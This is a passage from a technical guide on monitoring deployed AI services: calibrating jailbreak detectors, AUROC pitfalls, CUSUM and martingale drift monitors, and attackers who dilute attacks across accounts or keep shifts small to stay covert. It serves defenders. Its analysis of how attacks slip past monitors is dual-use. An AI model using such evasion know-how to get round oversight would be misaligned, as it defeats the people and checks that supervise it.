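- **MTK** compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored harmless and malicious prompts.
- **GradSafe** uses gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its weights.
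- **HiddenDetect** looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- **A linear probe** is the simplest of the probes described earlier.

They ran each on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and 12 families of attack. For comparison, they added a monitor that flags high-perplexity text.

They set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the rate on harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection. MTK flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of these. GradSafe, the probe and the perplexity monitor exceeded 5 per cent on all four models, and HiddenDetect did so on three. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of monitor and model exceeded 5 per cent.

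With a calibration set of only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the false-alarm rate to about 9 per cent, but most of the rates on ToxicChat were higher. The rate was lower when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat instead of Dolly, so the main problem was the type of prompt. Dolly's tidy instructions received lower scores than real users' messages, which made the threshold too low.

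Poor calibration had also made MTK look better at catching attacks. With the Dolly threshold, it detected an average of 96.5 per cent of attacks across the 12 families on Llama-2, but it also flagged 23.6 per cent of ToxicChat's harmless prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, the false-positive rate fell to 5.4 per cent and average detection fell to 57 per cent.

The best remedy is to collect a new calibration set from live traffic. If the mix of requests has changed in a known way, the operator can instead reweight the old set, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe. Suppose contracts made up 20 per cent of the calibration set but now make up 40 per cent of traffic. The operator would give each contract a weight of 2 and every other request a weight of 0.75, then find the quantile of the weighted scores. This works only if harmless contracts still score as they did before.

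False positives can also fall mostly on one group while the overall rate stays on target. To prevent this, an operator can calculate a separate threshold for each group, such as each language. Each group then needs its own minimum calibration set, so a target of 0.01 per cent would require 9,999 harmless requests in Welsh alone.

### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (called AUC in the first section), the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Most of that area comes from false-positive rates too high for any service to use.

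Suppose every attack of a certain kind scores higher than 94 per cent of harmless requests and lower than the other 6 per cent. The AUROC is high, at 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5 per cent of harmless requests catches none of the attacks. Lowering the threshold to flag the top 7 per cent catches all of them.

Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern with SAA, a family of attacks that adds a template and an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but detected only 11.4 per cent of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 7.6 per cent, MTK detected all of them. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918, and MTK detected 0.2 per cent of the attacks.

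The original SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with 850 different requests. MTK still detected only 11.2 per cent of them on Llama-2 and 0.7 per cent on Llama-3, compared with 93.5 and 96.9 per cent without the suffix. The suffix therefore prevented MTK from detecting most of the requests, although nobody had designed it to do so.

More than one detector had this problem. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable family of attacks had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20 per cent at the 5 per cent target. At a target of 1 per cent, no detector that used the model's internal signals had an average detection rate above 41.6 per cent across the families. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but an average detection rate of only 17.4 per cent.

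The perplexity monitor, which is simpler, sometimes caught prompts that the other monitor missed. At the 1 per cent target, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because the suffixes look like gibberish. Its average detection rate over all families was at most 17.1 per cent, so it would work only as an addition. An operator who runs both has to divide the permitted false positives between them, for example 0.03 per cent for one and 0.015 per cent for the other.

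Adding examples of a missed attack to the detector's stored prompts can help, but other attacks may then get through. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, but average detection of the other families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 43.8 to 32.4 per cent and of the others from 47.2 to 9.5 per cent. They recalculated the threshold each time, so an outdated threshold did not cause these losses. After any such change, an operator needs to repeat the whole procedure, including the test on each family.

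The models in the study are small and old, and some of the detectors were adapted from the originals, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The attackers also didn't try to evade the detectors, so an adaptive attacker could do better. Even the 1 per cent target is more than 20 times the email service's limit of 0.045 per cent. The study's 500 harmless prompts are too few to check a rate that low, because the expected number of false flags is only 0.2.

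### Requests before the first flag

The detection rate also affects how long an attacker can continue. Suppose the monitor flags each attack request with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that the first flag comes on request k is (1 − d)^(k − 1) × d, and the average number of requests up to and including the first flag is:

1/d

At a detection rate of 50 per cent, it takes an average of two requests to detect an attacker, and at 30 per cent it takes 3.3. An attacker who sends one request an hour would then be detected within a few hours.

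The formula fails when some attackers are harder to detect than others. Suppose the monitor catches 95 per cent of requests from half the attackers and 5 per cent from the other half. If both groups send equally many requests, the overall detection rate is still 50 per cent. But the monitor catches attackers in the first group after 1.05 requests on average and those in the second after 20, so the average over all attackers is about 10.5 requests instead of the two that the formula gives.

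The differences in *Beyond AUROC* are more extreme. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-3 was 74.2 per cent, which would put the first flag at about 1.3 requests on average. If each attacker instead picks one of the 12 families at random and sticks to it, the average is about 43 requests, even if detections within each family are independent. Nearly all of that average comes from SAA, for which MTK flagged 1 of 500 prompts, so the figure is very uncertain.

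Requests within a family are unlikely to be independent either. On Llama-2, the SAA prompts scored so close together that a small change in the threshold could change the share MTK caught from about a tenth to all of them. An attacker's successive queries also tend to be alike, as in the attacks that Chen and colleagues studied. If one scores just below the threshold, the next probably will too, and an attacker who finds a version that works has reason to reuse it. If all 100 of the email service's daily attacks came from one person using one template, a detection rate of 50 per cent could mean that the monitor flags all 100 on some days and none on others.

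## Set the threshold for a continuous stream and calculate the delay

The critical values for drift given earlier apply to a single comparison, but a stream monitor repeats the comparison for as long as it runs.

### Repeated tests and two promises

Suppose the email service tests each day's traffic for drift at the 5 per cent level. If the days are independent, the chance of no false alarm in 30 normal days is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 79 per cent. Over 90 normal days it is 99 per cent.

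A stricter daily test at a level of 0.17 per cent (5 per cent divided by 30) keeps the chance of a false alarm in one month to about 5 per cent. But a monitor usually has no end date, and at any fixed level it will eventually raise a false alarm.

The operator can instead ask for one of two guarantees. One is a long average time to false alarm, γ. If γ is a year, the monitor runs on normal data for an average of a year before it raises a false alarm. The actual time varies widely and roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of a false alarm is about 8 per cent in the first month and 63 per cent in the first year.

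The other guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. (In the previous section, α was the false-positive rate for single requests.) If α is 1 per cent, the chance of any false alarm stays within 1 per cent even if the monitor runs for decades. This guarantee is stronger, but it lengthens the detection delay. It makes sense if an alarm leads to something drastic, such as withdrawing the model. If a false alarm takes only an hour to investigate, a γ of a year is probably enough.

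### How CUSUM adds up evidence

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is the standard method for the first promise. It needs two probability distributions, one for normal readings and one for readings after the change. For each reading x, the monitor calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

L = log (probability of x after the change / probability of x in normal operation)

L is positive if the reading fits the changed distribution better and negative if it fits the normal one better. If the operator knew when the change might have begun, the monitor could simply add up L from that moment. As the operator doesn't know, the monitor needs the largest sum over all possible starting points. It can find this without going back over old readings. Whenever the running sum falls below zero, the readings so far count against a change, so a later starting point must be better and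 the sum restarts from zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + L(t)), with an alarm when S(t) ≥ h

Suppose the readings are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation, and the operator wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the mean. If the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution both before and after the rise, L is x − 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.9, 1.1, −0.4 and 2.3 then give sums of 0, 1.4, 2.0, 1.1 and 2.9. Together, these readings begin to suggest a change, although none is extraordinary by itself.

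### Formulas for false alarms and delay

After the change, S rises on average by D(changed‖normal) per reading. This is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the changed distribution is from the normal one. Before the change, L averages −D(normal‖changed), so S keeps falling back to zero. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give two approximations, which they credit to Khan:

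mean time to false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D(normal‖changed)

mean delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / D(changed‖normal)

The first formula comes from tracking e^S − S − 1 during normal operation. Each new reading multiplies e^S by a likelihood ratio that averages exactly 1 on normal data, so the average of e^S stays the same. Meanwhile, −S rises by an average of D(normal‖changed) per reading, so the whole quantity grows at that rate. It starts at 0 and equals e^h − h − 1 when S reaches h, so dividing that value by the growth rate gives the average time to a false alarm. Restarting S at zero makes little difference because the quantity is almost flat there. The same argument with e^−S + S − 1, applied to data after the change, gives the delay.

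Raising the threshold is a good bargain, because the time to false alarm grows exponentially with h while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for a fixed change, the best possible delay grows as:

log γ / D(changed‖normal)

Lorden measured delay in the worst case. For CUSUM, this is a change that begins when S is zero, because any evidence already in the sum can only make the alarm earlier. He showed that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay as γ becomes very large, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it does so for every γ.

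The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the shortest average delay when a change arrives long after launch and the operator has already restarted the monitor after many false alarms. It adds the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points of the change, while Cusum takes the largest. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) examined this case, and in its calculations the difference between the two methods was significant only for small changes.

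### One false alarm a year

The email service could apply CUSUM to the number of flags per hour. With 500 flags a day, it expects about 21 an hour. If flags arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 4.6 an hour. A sustained rise of one standard deviation would add about 110 flags a day. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, that means about 220 extra attacks a day on top of the usual 100.

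If the operator accepts one false alarm a year, γ is 8,760 hourly readings. For a shift of μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2 in both directions, so here it is 0.5:

1. The false-alarm formula gives e^h − h − 1 = 8,760 × 0.5 = 4,380, so h is about 8.4.
2. The delay formula gives (8.39 − 1) / 0.5, or about 14.8 hours.

In that time the attackers would have sent about 135 extra attacks. Lorden's formula alone gives a different delay, 18.2 hours, because it describes how the delay grows for large γ and leaves out terms that still matter at this scale.

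The threshold of 8.4 is higher than necessary. Both formulas assume that S equals h when the alarm sounds, but a single reading can push S well past h. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) uses a correction by David Siegmund that replaces h in both formulas with h + 1.166 when the readings are standardised and the shift is one standard deviation. The sum h + 1.166 then has to equal 8.39, so the threshold falls to about 7.2. The delay stays at 14.8 hours because the same sum goes into the delay formula. An operator who kept the threshold at 8.4 would get a false alarm about every three years and wait 17 hours to detect a real shift.

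| Average time to false alarm | Corrected threshold | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.3 | 7.0 hours |
| 1 month | 4.8 | 9.8 hours |
| 1 year | 7.2 | 14.8 hours |
| 10 years | 9.5 | 19.4 hours |

Accepting a false alarm every month instead of every year shortens the detection delay by only five hours. By contrast, a monitor that tested each hour separately would need a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations for a γ of one year. After the shift, only 0.36 per cent of readings would exceed that threshold, so detection would take 276 hours on average, or more than 11 days.

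The table also helps when there are many streams. If the service ran a separate monitor for each of 1,000 companies, a γ of one year would produce almost three false alarms a day in total. To reduce that to one a year, each monitor would need a γ of 1,000 years. The delay would then be about 28.6 hours, less than double the delay at a γ of one year.

Taking readings more often would not help much with a shift of this size. Ten-minute counts would give six times as many readings, but each would contain a sixth of the evidence, so the mean delay would still be 14.8 hours. Shorter intervals help when a change is large enough to detect in one or two readings.

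### When the shift or the baseline is not as planned

CUSUM requires the operator to specify the distribution after a change, but an operator rarely knows how large a shift will be. Siegmund's formula can also be used to calculate the delay for shifts the monitor was not designed for. With the threshold of 7.2, a rise of two standard deviations takes about 5.4 hours to detect, compared with 4.4 hours for a monitor designed for that shift. A rise of half a standard deviation takes about 70 hours instead of 48. The design still works reasonably well when the guess is wrong by a factor of two, though an attacker may choose a much smaller change.

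Errors in the baseline are more damaging. If normal readings average a quarter of a standard deviation above the baseline mean, the average time to false alarm falls from a year to about 20 days. Even a baseline mean from a week of independent hourly readings has a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations. If the baseline mean is too low by that amount, the average time to false alarm falls to about four and a half months. The operator should therefore collect the baseline over a longer period or set the threshold higher than the formula gives.

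### Betting against normal behaviour

Betting tests provide the lifetime limit. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the traffic is abnormal. Each observation multiplies the wealth by a factor that must average at most 1 when traffic is normal. The gambler can choose how to bet before each observation. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

For α of 1 per cent, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 100. Suppose many gamblers play against normal traffic and each stops on reaching 100. The bets are at best fair, so the gamblers' average wealth can't exceed their starting wealth of 1, and at most one in 100 can reach 100, however long they play. This is Ville's inequality.

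After a change, a good betting strategy makes the logarithm of the wealth grow steadily. The delay is then roughly:

log(1/α) / mean log growth per observation

With α at 1 per cent and a mean growth of 0.05, the delay is 4.6 / 0.05, or about 92 observations. Reducing α to 0.1 per cent raises the delay to 138.

Timans and colleagues bet on a model's errors. For each labelled example, their monitor multiplies the wealth by:

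1 + λ × (loss − highest acceptable average loss)

Here λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the email service accepts an error rate of 3 per cent in its spam filter and sets λ to 1. Each error multiplies the wealth by 1.97, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.97. If the true error rate is 6 per cent from the start, the log of the wealth grows by about 0.012 per label, so the wealth takes about 380 labels to reach the alarm threshold of 100, which is nearly eight days at 50 labels a day.

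A conformal martingale tracks the wealth from a series of bets on how each observation's score ranks among the scores so far. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.) The monitor scores how unusual each observation is and calculates a p-value, roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high. If the order of the data carries no information, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.02 raises it by 48 per cent and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40 per cent. Unlike CUSUM, this method requires no assumption about how scores are distributed before or after the change.

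### Why a late change takes longer to detect

The delay of 92 observations holds only if the wealth is still 1 when the change begins. In practice, bets against normal traffic tend to lose, so the wealth shrinks before the change. Suppose the log of the wealth falls by 0.01 per observation in normal operation. After 4,000 normal observations it is −40, and at a growth of 0.05 per observation after the change, it takes 800 observations to get back to zero. The delay is then about 890 observations instead of 92.

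CUSUM avoids this by restarting from zero whenever its sum turns negative. In betting terms, each restart gives a losing gambler new money. If this continues forever, the gambler will eventually reach 100 by luck, so CUSUM can't guarantee a lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that some extra delay is unavoidable. Under a lifetime limit, every monitor has to become more cautious as time passes, even one that knows both distributions in advance. For a change that could come around observation t, the delay must sometimes be at least of the order of:

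log(t/α) / D(changed‖normal)

If t is one year of hourly readings, α is 1 per cent and D is 0.5, this expression equals about 27 hours, compared with 14.8 for CUSUM with a γ of one year. The expression gives only an order of magnitude, but it shows roughly how much the stronger guarantee lengthens the delay.

Their monitor comes close to this limit by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing but holds only a small share of the money. After 4,000 normal observations, that share is about one part in 400,000, and growing it back to the full initial wealth takes about 260 observations at a growth of 0.05. This is much better than 800, although the monitor also needs some time to learn which way to bet.

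### Three recent martingale monitors

WATCH, the 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to ignore harmless changes in the inputs. When it detects a change, it starts reweighting the calibration examples to match the new inputs, and it raises an alarm only if the weighted scores still look abnormal. In a test on medical spending data, an ordinary conformal martingale raised alarms after a change that had not made the predictions less reliable, but WATCH did not.

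Prinster and colleagues also tested changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers, using data on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. With α at 1 per cent, the average delays were 116, 190 and 173 observations. The ordinary martingale was about as fast, so the weighting reduced needless alarms without slowing detection. An earlier betting method that tracked errors directly took between 475 and 813 observations. WATCH needs correct answers for these tests, so at the email service, with 50 labels a day, its delays would be two to four days plus the wait for the labels.

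WATCH can instead guarantee a long average time to false alarm by using the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. With γ set to 20,000 observations, its detection delays were 12 to 18 per cent shorter.

An ordinary conformal martingale adds new observations to the set it uses to rank later ones, so a change can gradually become part of what counts as normal, as with a rolling baseline. Shaer and colleagues addressed this in 2026 with a method that keeps the calibration set fixed. Both of the newer methods below build on that idea.

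*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) derives the exact probability of each possible next rank when the calibration set is fixed. Nine calibration scores divide the scale into ten gaps, and the first live score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the fourth, that gap is probably wider than average, so the chance that the second score also falls there rises from 1/10 to 2/11. The monitor bets against these updated probabilities. Shaer and colleagues' method instead allows for errors in the calibration set by reducing every bet, which wastes evidence when the set is small.

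Kuang and Xia set α at 5 per cent and tested the method on small photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. The damage began with the first live image, and the monitor scored each image by how uncertain a classifier was about it. With 50 calibration images, the method needed 20 live images to detect the change in 80 per cent of runs, while Shaer and colleagues' method needed 94. With 30 calibration images, the two methods needed 23 and 3,757 live images respectively.

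The main version of the method, which bets that scores have become generally higher or lower, almost never detected a change that spread the scores out without moving their centre. A second version, which bets on the spread, detected nearly all such changes within 1,000 observations. Giving each version half of the initial wealth covers both cases. This reduces the wealth by at most a factor of two compared with using the better version alone, which delays the alarm by at most about 14 observations at a growth of 0.05 per observation.

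Kuang and Xia also prove that a small calibration set limits detection however long the monitor runs, because even an endless stream shows only what traffic looks like now, not whether it has changed. With 20 calibration scores, α at 5 per cent and a shift of half a standard deviation, no method that provides this guarantee for every possible distribution can detect more than about 72 per cent of changes.

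Their guarantee is weaker for late changes because their limit on the delay grows with the square root of the length of the normal period, while Liu and colleagues' limit grows only with its logarithm. In simulations of a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method rose from 24 observations for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000 normal observations. Liu and colleagues' monitor detected 90 per cent of the late changes within 72 observations, whereas the older method took 245.

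| Monitor | What it treats as normal | Labels needed | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues (WATCH) | Only the inputs may change, and the weights correct for it | Yes | Changed relation between inputs and answers, α = 1% | Average of 116 to 190 observations |
| Kuang and Xia | Calibration and live scores are independent and come from one distribution | No | Damaged images from the start, 50 calibration images, α = 5% | 20 images for 80% detection |
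| Liu and colleagues | Same as Kuang and Xia | No | Damaged images after 8,000 clean ones, 1,000 calibration images, α = 5% | Median of 51 images |

The delays in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the data, false-alarm limits and summary figures all differ. Neither of the two newer papers tests the other's method. Liu and colleagues have the better theory and more extensive tests for late changes, but their monitor requires much more computation. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of observations, so it should be able to handle a year of hourly readings but not a single day of the email service's individual requests.

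In all the image tests, every image after the change was damaged. As with a KS window, a change that affects only a small share of traffic would take far longer to detect.

### Seasonal and dependent data

The formulas for CUSUM and the guarantees of the two newer martingales assume independent readings from an unchanging distribution, but email traffic doesn't behave that way. Suppose the service's baseline is an average over the whole week, and readings during the nine-hour working day run 1.5 standard deviations above it. CUSUM then gains about 1 per hour and crosses the threshold of 7.2 on most working days. A martingale monitor would also eventually raise an alarm, which would be correct in that the data don't all come from one distribution, but useless to the operator.

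The usual remedy is to compare each reading with the average for the same hour of the week. This requires 168 averages, and several weeks of data to make each one reasonably accurate. Holidays and the end of the month may need their own adjustments.

Dependence between readings is harder to see on a chart. If a busy hour tends to be followed by another, CUSUM partly counts the same evidence twice. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.5 and halves with each further hour, a long sum of readings has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. With that variance, the false-alarm formula gives a γ of a few days instead of a year. The operator can subtract the part of each reading that the previous one predicts and run CUSUM on the remainder, or simply raise the threshold.

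Early versions of WATCH's main theorem omitted the condition that each observation may depend on the values of earlier ones but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations, and they say that this does not affect their experiments. Hourly traffic would violate the condition, however, because the most recent hour is usually a better predictor of the next one than an hour from last week.

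Timans and colleagues' test is more robust because it does not require independent observations. It requires only that the expected error rate, given all earlier data, stays at or below the limit. A spam filter with an error rate of 1 per cent on weekdays and 2 per cent on Sundays would satisfy a limit of 3 per cent despite the weekly pattern. If the Sunday rate were 4 per cent, the test's guarantee would no longer apply, but an alarm would then indicate a real problem.

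Whichever method the operator chooses, it is worth running the monitor on past traffic, in its original order, before relying on the calculated γ. A year of past traffic without a false alarm is encouraging but not conclusive, because this would happen 37 per cent of the time if the true γ were one year, and 5 per cent of the time if it were four months.

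## Test against an attacker who stays close to normal

A threshold calculated from harmless requests limits false flags, but it promises nothing about attacks, because the calculation contains none. In general, an operator can say only this:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + distance between attack scores and harmless scores

The total variation distance defined earlier limits how much more likely an attack is than normal activity to score above the threshold. If the distance is half a percentage point and the false-positive rate is 0.045 per cent, the email service's monitor catches at most 0.545 per cent of attacks. At 100 attacks a day, that is at most about one every two days.

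Three things can bring the two distributions close together. Attackers may mix their requests with so much harmless traffic that the totals hardly change, or they may keep each change small. The monitor may also misjudge the same requests as the model it protects, even when nobody is trying to evade either one.

### Dilution across accounts

With the loose threshold from the first worked example, the monitor flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, or about 10,000 a day, and 90 of the 100 attacks. If harmless flags are independent, their daily number has a standard deviation of:

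√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 100

The 90 extra flags are less than one standard deviation, and chance alone produces a rise that large on nearly one day in five. But if all 100 attack requests come from one account that sends nothing else, that account has 90 flags, while a harmless account with 100 requests would have about one. The chance that a harmless account with that many requests gets even ten flags is less than 1 in 10 million.

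Most attackers with several accounts fall between these extremes. Suppose the service has 100,000 customers who each send ten requests a day, and each of the attacker's accounts also sends ten, including some harmless ones. The operator could review every account with at least two flags in a day, or only those with at least three.

| Accounts sharing the 100 attacks | Attack requests per account | Attack accounts with two or more flags | Attack accounts with three or more flags |
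|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 4 | 25 | 24 |
| 50 | 2 | 41 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 0 or 1 |
| Harmless accounts reviewed | – | about 430 | about 11 |

Requiring two flags just about fits the reviewers' limit of 500, although reading an account's history takes longer than reading one request. In practice, more harmless accounts would also reach two flags, because harmless flags tend to fall on the same people. A fraud investigator, for example, may forward scam emails to the assistant every day.

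A longer record helps if the attacker keeps the same accounts. An account that sends one attack a day collects about 30 flags in 30 days, while an ordinary customer collects three. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping such a history to catch decomposition attacks. An attacker who keeps opening new accounts leaves only a short history in each.

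### Pooling evidence from many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, therefore group conversations by content instead of by account. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request or action a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar conversations, whichever accounts they came from. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one.
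3. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster.
4. If the sum crosses a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack. A single request with a high enough score also triggers this step.

Like the query-similarity detectors described earlier, this monitor looks for related requests, but it also measures how suspicious they are, so a thousand customers asking for help with the same tax form should not cause an alarm. It is fast enough for live traffic because it compares each conversation with the cluster centres instead of with every earlier conversation.

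The researchers had AI agents split cybersecurity exercises into pieces and carry out each piece in a separate account. They mixed these attacks with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. The pooled monitor detected the attacks about 30 per cent earlier than an ordinary monitor built on the same language model, and it added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests.

The advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. The larger ratio tested, 100 to 1, is far below the email service's 9,999 to 1, so the service probably would not get the full 30 per cent. The test also counted every cybersecurity exercise as an attack, while the harmless conversations were mainly about software and websites. A service with many legitimate security researchers as customers would find it harder to tell attacks from harmless use.

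### A change that shrinks as the threshold rises

Dilution depends partly on which streams the operator monitors, but an attacker can also keep the change small in the most closely monitored stream.

In Lorden's formula, the detection delay for a change of fixed size grows with log γ, where γ is the average time to false alarm. Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who knows γ and makes a smaller change when γ is larger. They call the attacker covert if the delay grows in proportion to γ itself, which means that the monitor takes as long to detect the attack, up to a constant factor, as it does to raise a false alarm.

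The result depends on the product γ × D(normal‖changed), where D is the KL divergence:

- If the product keeps growing as γ increases, the delay is roughly log(γD) / D, which becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of γ.
- If the product settles at a fixed value, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ.
- If the product shrinks to zero, the delay is approximately γ.

For a shift of μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2, as before, so the attacker is covert if μ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√γ.

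The square root comes from comparing the attack's effect on the evidence with that of chance. Each reading after the change adds μ²/2 to the evidence on average, so γ readings add γμ²/2. Over the same period, chance moves the total by about μ√γ. If μ is 1/√γ, the attack contributes 0.5 and chance about 1, so the evidence remains hard to distinguish from noise throughout the γ readings. The delay in this case is 0.56γ.

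The same scaling holds when an attacker makes the readings more variable without changing their mean. It also holds when the readings follow an exponential distribution, a common model for the time between requests.

### Why the slowest attack is not the most damaging

A very small attack may run for months but achieve little. In a companion paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) measure the damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the delay. They analyse a stream that the monitor observes continuously, for which the two CUSUM formulas given earlier are exact.

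The table shows the results of those formulas for the email service's hourly flag counts, with γ set to one year (8,760 hours). As before, a shift of one standard deviation means about 220 extra attacks a day.

| Shift in standard deviations | Extra attacks a day | Mean delay in hours | Damage (shift × delay) | Extra attacks before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | 15 | 15 | 135 |
| 0.3 | 66 | 111 | 33 | 300 |
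| 0.1 | 22 | 581 | 58 | 530 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 2,384 | 72 | 650 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 5,097 | 51 | 470 |
| 0.003 | 0.7 | 7,328 | 22 | 200 |

The damage is greatest at a shift of about 0.035, where the attacker sends roughly eight extra attacks a day for 85 days. Smaller attacks last longer but do less total harm. An operator can therefore concentrate on shifts in the middle of the table instead of trying to detect ever smaller ones.

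The greatest possible damage in these formulas is about 0.77√γ, so the advice about γ changes when the attacker picks the worst shift for each γ. Accepting a false alarm every month instead of every year saved only five hours against a fixed shift of one standard deviation, but against this attacker it reduces the greatest damage from 72 to 21, or from about 660 extra attacks to 190. That is worthwhile if the service can investigate a false alarm in an hour.

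The conclusion about slow attacks assumes that damage is proportional to the shift. That assumption is reasonable for spam, where half as many messages do about half the harm. If every attack, however small, did the same harm per hour, total harm would grow with the detection delay, and the slowest attack would do the most.

The formulas also assume independent readings and a shift that stays constant once it begins. Most importantly, they assume a CUSUM tuned to the exact shift the attacker chose. The service's monitor is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, so by Siegmund's formula it would take about 2,500 hours instead of 581 to detect a shift of 0.1, and the greatest possible damage would be about 258 instead of 72.

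The service can recover part of the loss by running four CUSUMs, tuned to shifts of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03. If each had a γ of four years, together they would raise about one false alarm a year. The one tuned to 0.1 would detect a shift of that size in about 35 days, compared with 106 days for the single monitor.

Detection is also limited by how accurately the operator knows the baseline. Estimating the normal mean to within 0.01 standard deviations takes about 10,000 independent hourly readings, or more than a year of data, and few services stay unchanged for that long. A monitor can't distinguish a baseline error of 0.03 standard deviations from an attack that shifts the mean by the same amount. The figures in the table are therefore close to the best that any monitor of total hourly flags could achieve.

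Counting flags separately for each account can speed up detection more than choosing a better threshold. If the eight extra attacks a day all came from one company that sends 1,000 requests a day, they would add about four flags a day to an account that normally has one every two days. The attack would stand out within a day or two, whereas it could go unnoticed in the total for 85 days.

### Gradual drift in simulated robots

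The theory above describes a small change that begins suddenly. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested slowly growing changes on four simulated robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and three types of monitor raised an alarm if the prediction errors became unusual. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the robot's speed readings that grew at a constant rate for the remaining 700 steps. The test covered 16 rates, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, monitor and rate.

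As the drift rate increased, the monitors went from almost never detecting the drift to almost always detecting it over a narrow range of rates. That range shifted roughly tenfold between settings of the same monitor on the same robot. The robot with the most accurate predictions needed the fastest drift before its monitors detected anything, and making the prediction network larger reduced its errors without changing the range. An operator therefore can't work out the slowest detectable drift from the model's accuracy and has to measure it.

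The sharp boundary partly reflects the length of the runs. At a rate of 0.0003 per step, the added error reaches only 0.21 after 700 steps. A drift too slow to detect in 700 steps might become obvious after 7,000 if the monitor keeps comparing new data with a fixed baseline. An updated baseline could absorb the drift, as with the poisoned baselines discussed earlier.

Hong also tested an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and no monitor detected it at any strength. Hong's explanation is that the positive and negative errors cancel out, but this seems incomplete because the monitors used squared prediction errors, which are never negative. The cyclical error was also much smaller than the growing one at the same strength. At a strength of 0.01, it never exceeded 0.01, while the growing error reached 7. The result justifies including cyclical changes in a test, but it doesn't show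 that they are undetectable.

At a drift rate of 0.05, one of the robots, a single-legged hopper, fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any monitor had raised an alarm. The monitors needed about 50 steps of data. However, the hopper also fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, so late alarms don't explain every fall.

False alarms are another weakness of the experiment. On one two-legged robot, the monitors raised alarms in 12 to 44 per cent of runs with almost no drift, and a CUSUM raised them in more than 95 per cent of runs with no drift, because normal prediction errors changed over time. The study is a single-author preprint about artificial drift in simulated movement, so its numbers don't apply to a language model, but its method of increasing the drift step by step until the monitor responds would be easy to use on one.

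### Requests that both model and monitor misjudge

A monitor can also miss attacks that are neither rare nor small. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) asks whether monitors catch the harmful requests that matter most, which are those the model would otherwise answer.

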